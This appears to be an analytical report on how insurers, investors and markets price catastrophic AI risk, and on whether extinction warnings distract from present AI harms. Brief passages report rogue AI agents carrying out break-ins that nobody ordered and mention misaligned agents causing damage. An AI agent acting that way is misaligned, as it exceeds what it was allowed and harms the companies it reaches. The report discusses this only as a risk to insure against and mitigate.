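Insurers say their main fear is that one fault could hit many clients at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's faulty AI agent, but not a thousand simultaneous losses from a fault in a shared model. On a smaller scale, Lyons says an AI system that inspects goods on a production line can pass an entire defective run if its settings are wrong, leading to thousands of identical claims.

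Suppose an insurer sells each of 1,000 companies a policy that pays $1 million if the company's AI system fails, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The table compares systems that fail independently with systems that all rely on one model and fail together. It assumes that investors want an 8% annual return on the money the insurer must keep in reserve.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
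|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| What a typical year brings | 4 to 16 claims | No claims |
| Chance that claims exceed $20 million | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Reserve that makes the insurer very likely to pay in full | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly premium per client | $11,600 | $90,000 |

The average loss is the same, but the premium is almost eight times as high when the failures happen at the same time. Few companies would pay $90,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. An insurer that charged the lower premium and kept only $20 million in reserve would appear very profitable for decades, then pay its clients only 2% of their claims when the failures happened.

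The failures don't have to be perfectly linked to cause trouble. If each policy's yearly claims have a standard deviation of s (a measure of how far they typically stray from the average), and the correlation between any two policies is c, the standard deviation for n policies is

s√(n + n(n − 1)c)

The standard deviation of one client's claims, s, is about $99,500 here. For 1,000 clients, the standard deviation of total claims is $3.1 million with no correlation, $31.6 million with a correlation of only 0.1, and $99.5 million with complete correlation. Insurers normally make claims more predictable by selling more policies, but this depends on clients being independent. Four times as many clients only double the standard deviation if they are independent, but quadruple it if they share a failure. Spreading policies across countries and industries may not help either. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher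 Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many of them at once.

### Caution or a sales opportunity?

Insurers may also exclude AI so that they can sell cover for it separately. They excluded hacking from ordinary policies about twenty years ago, then built a market in cyber insurance that was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer quoted in Covington's *Who is liable when artificial intelligence makes mistakes* (2026), sees insurers doing the same with AI and an opportunity for them to sell more insurance.

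John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, argues that broad AI exclusions would create confusion and says there have been very few AI claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer isn't certain that AI has created any risk insurers have never considered before. Brokers make money by arranging cover, so they have a reason to object to exclusions, but with so few claims, insurers can't easily show they are responding to actual losses.

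The July break-ins were closer to a loss of control. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that within weeks MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies. A typical policy covers damage by an attacker, and it is unclear whether an AI agent that nobody told to attack counts as one. But Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide to 2026 renewals, describes cyber policies as the most stable source of AI cover. If insurers expected rogue AI to break into thousands of companies soon, they would probably be withdrawing from cyber insurance first.

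Limits on cover are better evidence of how insurers see the risk than exclusions are, because an insurer can't increase its sales by limiting how much cover it sells. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client, and that OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. A disaster that killed a million people would do about $10 trillion of harm, so OpenAI's insurance would cover about 0.003% of it.

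CSIS worries that AI adoption will slow if insurers withdraw cover, since many businesses avoid activities they can't insure. This would mostly restrain companies that deploy AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop it, have kept building stronger models with far less insurance than they might need, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own money.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

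Nearly every US state requires drivers to insure against harming other people. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes a similar rule for AI developers, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a financial reason to judge safety accurately. American car insurers fund crash tests for the same reason. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that liability grows automatically with the danger and lets developers choose the precautions, since they often know best how to reduce the risk cheaply.

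The comparison with car insurance is weak for AI catastrophes. Cars crash every day, so insurers can learn which ones are dangerous, but they may learn little about a developer's chance of causing a huge accident from its record of small ones. Insurers would also need to judge how dangerous a model is. That is harder than measuring how fast AI is improving, which METR couldn't establish at Anthropic. Compulsory insurance could still work for lesser harms, and the inspections it pays for might uncover faults that also matter for larger harms.

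US nuclear insurance is a possible model for covering AI losses too large for one company. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear site must carry around $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every US reactor must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Reddy, who has written about applying this model to AI, explains that it was meant to give companies a reason to keep spending on safety even when possible damages exceed everything they own. Pooling also gives each company a reason to watch its rivals, because it would help pay for their mistakes.

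Eight frontier developers could match the nuclear pool by promising $2 billion each, which they could probably afford. But $16 billion is only 0.16% of the $10 trillion loss, so the incentive would still be far too small for the worst disasters. The developers could also all become unable to pay at once, because governments might respond to an AI catastrophe by shutting down the whole industry, making every developer's shares almost worthless. An electricity company with a damaged reactor, by contrast, can usually still sell power from its other reactors.

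CSIS proposes that the federal government cover losses too large for private insurers, but only after it has built a database of AI incidents that insurers can use to set reasonable prices. The delay is sensible, because if the government promised to pay for disasters before anyone could measure the risk, taxpayers would be subsidising the most dangerous developers. Compulsory insurance may change little in any case if developers fear falling behind more than paying for rare disasters, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests.

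AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose all their money if a specified disaster happens. Their prices would also give a public estimate of the danger. If investors accepted three percentage points a year more than a safe bond pays, they would presumably think the chance of the disaster was below 3% a year. The bonds could put a price on the risk of a disaster that did $100 billion of damage, but for extinction they would have the same flaw as the $1 billion policy.

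### What shareholders have voted for

Shareholders can put proposals about AI to a vote at a company's annual meeting. The best-known proposals so far asked for reports on more ordinary risks, and all failed.

| Company and date | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 37% |
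| Netflix, June 2024 | A similar report | About 43% |

Support of 43% is high for a proposal that management opposes, and it shows that many investors wanted to know more about AI. But the Apple and Netflix proposals came from the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions concerned about workers' rights, and none of the three proposals mentioned extinction. The votes also took place before the 2026 warnings.

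Shareholder votes could do little to restrain most frontier developers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders control most of those at Alphabet. Anthropic's founders have arranged similar protection, and OpenAI has no public shareholders who could propose resolutions.

### Pacing, and the price of Anthropic

Share prices are a poor guide to what investors thought of the September calls for pacing. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so US markets couldn't respond until Monday 14 September, the day President Trump attacked the idea. Investors might have sold chipmakers' shares that day because they expected developers to buy fewer chips, or bought them because they expected Trump to prevent a slowdown, whether or not they thought AI was dangerous.

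Anthropic's share sale in November was a clearer test, because buyers knew about both the pacing proposals and the company's warning of existential risk. OpenAI had postponed its own sale, and SpaceX, which sold shares in June, also had a rocket business. Anthropic expected to charge $70 to $78 a share. It sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking SpaceX's record of $75 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

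Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed just above $97, which was still 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

The sceptics Krudy quotes worried about the price. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald thought the valuation too high, given doubts about the size of the market and Anthropic's ability to keep competitors out. The investor Ken Fisher said there are often better times to buy a company's shares than when it first sells them. Similarly, British banks have reduced their exposure to AI because they fear a sharp fall in the sector, according to Noonan's *Top UK Regulator Says Banks Are Trimming AI Risk as Alarm Grows*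 (2026).

The high price suggests that buyers didn't expect pacing to hurt Anthropic's profits much. They may have thought that pacing wouldn't happen, or that it would protect Anthropic's lead. The price doesn't show that they dismissed the risk of extinction, because extinction would also destroy anything else they might have bought. Anthropic also sold only about 5% of its shares, so a fairly small group of enthusiasts could set the price while everyone else stayed out.

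### What interest rates can reveal

Fear of extinction should affect whether people save at all, even if it doesn't affect which investments they choose. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish build on this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024), which grew out of an online essay they published in January 2023.

People lend money if the interest makes it worth waiting to spend it. Someone who sees a 5% chance that everyone will be dead next year would want about $1.05 back for each dollar lent to break even. Someone who expects to be twice as rich next year would also want more back, because an extra dollar will matter less then. If it will matter half as much, that person would want $2. When many people think like this, fewer want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*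 (2023) makes the same argument, and adds that people who expected a disaster might bid up the prices of things they could enjoy before it happened.

Economists often write the relationship as

r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate (after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth in consumption they expect, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. As in Jones's model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The table assumes that ρ is 1% and γ is 1.

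| What people expect over the next ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year, no chance of extinction | 3% |
| Growth of 2%, and a 10% chance of extinction | 4% |
| Growth of 2%, and a 50% chance of extinction | 10% |
| Growth of 30%, no chance of extinction | 31% |

In theory, real interest rates rise when investors expect AI to bring either great prosperity or catastrophe, so a low rate is evidence against both expectations. Chow and his colleagues support this theory with data from many countries, where higher expected growth goes with higher real rates. They concluded in 2023 that markets expected neither outcome within the next few decades.

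Ten-year US government bonds that protect against inflation paid around 1.5% at the start of 2023. The rate rose to about 2.5% that October and was a little under 2% at the end of 2025. The theory predicts an overall rise like this if investors were taking AI more seriously, but central banks were also raising rates to fight inflation, and governments were borrowing heavily. The war that closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 makes more recent changes even harder to attribute to AI.

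An interest rate of 2% is hard to reconcile with a market that expects either 30% growth or a 50% chance of extinction within ten years. But a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, roughly what Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has suggested, would add only about one percentage point to the rate. The formula's error can easily be larger than that. It gives a rate of 3% with no extinction risk, yet the actual ten-year rate was below zero for much of 2020 and 2021.

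Investors could also be wrong, since the argument shows only what they believe. The usual reply is that anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 2% to 5%, its price would fall by 58%. A trader betting on that rise could profit before any disaster if other investors became frightened in time. But the trader might have to wait years and could run out of money first.

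People who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push interest rates down. Fear of a catastrophe that humanity survives would have the same effect, because savings are most valuable to people who have lost their income. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that AI halves everyone's consumption, and that a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half as much to spend. The interest rate would fall by about one percentage point, which would cancel the rise caused by a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Bond investors who believed in both dangers could therefore accept the same interest rate as investors who believed in neither.

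## Whether long-term risk takes attention from present problems

Critics of extinction warnings often say that the warnings do damage even if nobody acts on them, because they take attention that other problems need. One version of this argument is that talk of extinction makes the public, legislators and companies care less about the discrimination and fraud that AI already makes possible. Another is that managers who worry about a remote catastrophe neglect making their AI spending pay off. Some make the reverse claim, that quarterly targets leave managers no time for catastrophic risk.

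All three are claims about cause and effect, so examples of neglect aren't enough to prove them. If a company's chief executive talks about extinction while its hiring software discriminates against women, the talk is a distraction only if the company would otherwise have done more about the software.

The terms "short-term" and "long-term" also oversimplify the dispute. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, while AI that people can't control could do serious harm within a decade. Saeri and colleagues asked their expert panel to rate both dangers over the same five years. The two sides disagree more about whether AI could escape control at all than about when the harms would occur.

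### The smokescreen argument

The dispute is older than the 2026 warnings. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, researchers who study AI's social harms objected that it dwelt on speculative dangers and neglected damage the industry was already doing. That June, an editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. In early 2024, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven called vague ideas of extinction a "smokescreen" hiding "mundane but much more urgent issues", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

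Critics renewed the charge in September 2026, but with different problems in mind. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) complains of a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI is doing now. Lennard worries about data centres and AI weapons. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, thinks people who blindly believe the warnings will miss the danger of economic and social upheaval. These differences make the claim harder to test, because attention could fall for one problem but not another.

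The critics' best argument is about who sets the agenda in governments, universities and companies, and where money and talented people go. It can hold even if everyone still cares about discrimination. Bristow and colleagues summarise the complaint that people worried about extinction have been better organised, recruited more students and placed sympathisers in influential jobs, though they add that some people in AI safety dispute this. Companies also have a motive to talk about long-term risk instead of present harm. A developer that says a future system might threaten humanity may simply look responsible, whereas a lender that admits its AI unfairly rejects black applicants can expect a lawsuit.

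*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the argument that extinction talk distracts from present problems into four claims: that it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of present AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues find little support for any of these. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have long dominated debates about their own industries, and tobacco and energy executives did so while playing the dangers down. Companies can still respond to present problems, as Google did in 2024 when Sundar Pichai called its image generator's historically inaccurate pictures unacceptable and took the feature offline.

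In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller ones, which is close to the argument that long-term risk distracts from present problems. California has since passed SB 53, another bill on catastrophic risk, so this evidence is dated, but the new law doesn't show that legislators neglected other problems.

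Co-author Risto Uuk works at the institute behind the 2023 letter, so the analysis does not come from a neutral party. Its evidence on public interest is also fairly weak. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that online searches about AI ethics grew or held steady as extinction became a bigger topic. But interest in AI was growing across the board then, and searches about ethics might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

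Corporate documents are a better test of whether companies use talk of long-term risk to distract from present harms. In one study of these documents, developers of general-purpose AI were far more likely to acknowledge discrimination than misalignment, the opposite of what we would expect if they were using this tactic. But the study left out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders talk about extinction the most, so it doesn't rule out that those two companies use it.

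### An experiment with extinction headlines

The most direct test of the claim about present harms is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

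Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about AI threatening humanity, each with a few lines of text. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the ratings, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 69 hypotheses, which were registered in advance.

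| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

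Most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly or hardly changed when people read headlines about extinction. The ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. In the first study, people who had read about extinction thought AI clearly more capable of immediate harm. Participants also consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

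The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study found no fall. Its published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely. The difference between the two results may be due to chance, to half of the second group being British, or to people in the second study rating only one example of each kind of outcome. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The experiments therefore can't rule out a slight distraction, but they give no good reason to believe in a large one.

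### What the experiments leave open

The online post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the results as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The participants were members of the public, not executives, and gave their opinions after reading a handful of headlines. They could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas someone dividing a budget has to trade one off against the other. Participants in the first two studies did rank the risks, which forced a choice, but the published test of distraction relies on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accordingly counts the study as evidence against distraction in individuals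 but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention, where the critics' case is strongest.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, or a similar experiment on managers. The closest later work, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction mobilised people least, and those about jobs and children most. This doesn't show whether one message weakens another, but a subject that mobilises so few people would be a poor way to distract from present problems, at least among the general public.

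An experiment on managers would not be hard to run. Researchers could give several hundred risk managers the same imaginary budget, ask a random half to first read a briefing on extinction risk, and compare how much each half spends on preventing discrimination.

### Returns on AI spending

Worry about extinction could be hurting returns on AI only if managers were spending a lot of time on it, and there is little sign that they are. More ordinary obstacles seem to explain the slow progress. *The backwards AI pacing debate* (September 2026), by David Siegel, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques, argued that American companies are years behind the AI frontier and that pacing would therefore cost the economy "remarkably little". Siegel, who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, is no obvious defender of the leading developers' position, since he argued in *I argued with the father of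 open source for 2 years* (2026) that closing off AI would be a mistake.

Drawing on more than 100 conversations with chief executives, policy leaders and AI scientists, Siegel and his co-authors say it is a fallacy to assume that each improvement in AI models immediately raises economic output. Large companies have scattered data, old software and strict compliance rules, and very few tasks at an average Fortune 500 company need a frontier model. Only 7% of companies describe their data as completely ready for AI, and fewer than a quarter have a data strategy, according to Cloudera, which sells data-management software and so has an interest in the problem. On this view, companies could use a slowdown at the frontier to catch up with the models they already have.

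If Siegel is right, developers can slow down without stopping their customers from earning better returns. Executives in a survey reported by Fortune expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over three years, or $8 million for a company that produces $1 billion a year. AI's effect so far is unclear. US labour productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds the evidence too weak to attribute the increase to AI.

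Low returns could also mean that present models aren't good enough, and then slower progress on frontier models would hurt companies more than Siegel expects. His argument fits some uses better than others. An insurer that can't find its own customer records doesn't need a stronger model, but the banks repairing their software after the Mythos announcement did need one.

The call for faster adoption in Lichtenberg's article came from Ryan McManus, who heads the New York chapter of a national association of company directors. It is compatible with Siegel's position, because developers could build new models more slowly while customers learned faster to use existing ones. A board could still mistakenly take a call for slower development as a reason to put off using AI, but McManus blames slow adoption on a shortage of skilled people, caution and self-protection, not fear of extinction.

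His own example shows that hurrying can also hurt returns. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras, along with automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. The systems disappointed, and Ford rehired experienced engineers to train the systems and mentor younger staff. It has since returned to the top of the J.D. Power quality rankings. More careful testing at the start would have served Ford's present goals, and people worried about catastrophe want companies to make such testing a habit.

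### Shared remedies and a fixed budget

The usual reply to the critics is that present and future dangers have many of the same remedies. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey that van Erven criticised, told Scientific American that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Bristow and colleagues note that both camps worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also argues that present harms can make existential risks worse. For instance, if AI-generated falsehoods led people to distrust health officials, governments would find a deadly pandemic harder to contain.

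Some remedies help with only one kind of danger. Swoboda and colleagues, though sceptical of the distraction argument, concede that removing biased and toxic material from training data might reduce present harms without reducing existential risk. A company with a limited budget then has to choose between such remedies and work on existential risk.

Suppose a company has $20 million to spend on safety before it launches a more capable version of its AI agent, which banks use to assess loans and move money. The company could limit which accounts and systems the agent can reach, or pay staff to record and investigate anything unexpected the agent does. It could test whether the agent treats similar applicants differently because of race or sex. It could also delay the launch by six months for more safety research. The figures below are invented.

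| Measure | Cost | Present harm avoided | Cut in the chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | $6 million | $9 million | 20% |
| Incident reporting | $3 million | $4 million | 10% |
| Bias testing | $4 million | $8 million | None |
| Six-month delay | $15 million | $3 million | 30% |

All four measures would cost $28 million, which is more than the company can afford. Access controls and incident reporting are the easy decisions because they address both present and long-term risks. For example, limits that stop a thief from using the agent to empty accounts also give a misaligned agent fewer ways to do damage. The company should buy both measures whichever risk worries it more, which leaves $11 million.

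With that money, it could pay for bias testing and a 2.8-month delay, or skip the testing and delay for 4.4 months. The next table compares these plans with a full six-month delay. The table assumes that the cuts in risk can be added together, and that the cost and benefits of a delay are proportional to its length.

| Plan | Present harm avoided | Cut in the chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
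| Controls, reporting, bias testing and a 2.8-month delay | $22.4 million | 44% |
| Controls, reporting and a 4.4-month delay | $15.2 million | 52% |
| Reporting and a six-month delay | $7 million | 40% |

The full delay leaves too little money for access controls. This makes it worse than the first plan for both present problems and catastrophic risk, so even a manager who cared only about catastrophe should reject it.

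Choosing between the other two plans is harder. Dropping bias testing allows an extra $7.2 million of present harm and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a further 8% of its original level. If each life is worth $10 million and the catastrophe would kill a million people, dropping the testing is worthwhile when the original chance is above about nine in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the threshold falls to one in 900 million.

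Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 900 million from zero. A manager who reasoned this way could justify cutting almost any protection against present harm by citing a tiny chance of extinction. The critics' argument is strongest here, even if the manager is sincere. The law offers some protection, since US lenders may not discriminate by race or sex, however worthy their other spending. A sensible company would treat bias testing as a required expense and debate only the rest of the budget.

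The owners' financial interest favors the opposite choice. If the company is worth $5 billion and the original chance of a catastrophe is one in 100,000, the extra eight points are worth only $4,000 to them. One discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. A company run purely for its owners would keep the bias testing and probably wouldn't delay, as the reverse claim predicts.

In practice the cost of a delay is mostly lost sales, which few companies would charge to the safety team. The other three measures cost $13 million, so they all fit within the budget, and companies have to weigh the delay against the sales target instead of against bias testing. Chief executives already spend half of their planning time on the coming year, so they will often choose the sales target.

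The reverse claim, that quarterly goals take attention from catastrophic risk, has been tested even less than the other two. Researchers could start by checking when developers postpone launches for safety reasons. If the claim is right, postponements should be rarest in the last weeks of a financial quarter, when a missed launch does the most damage to that quarter's results.
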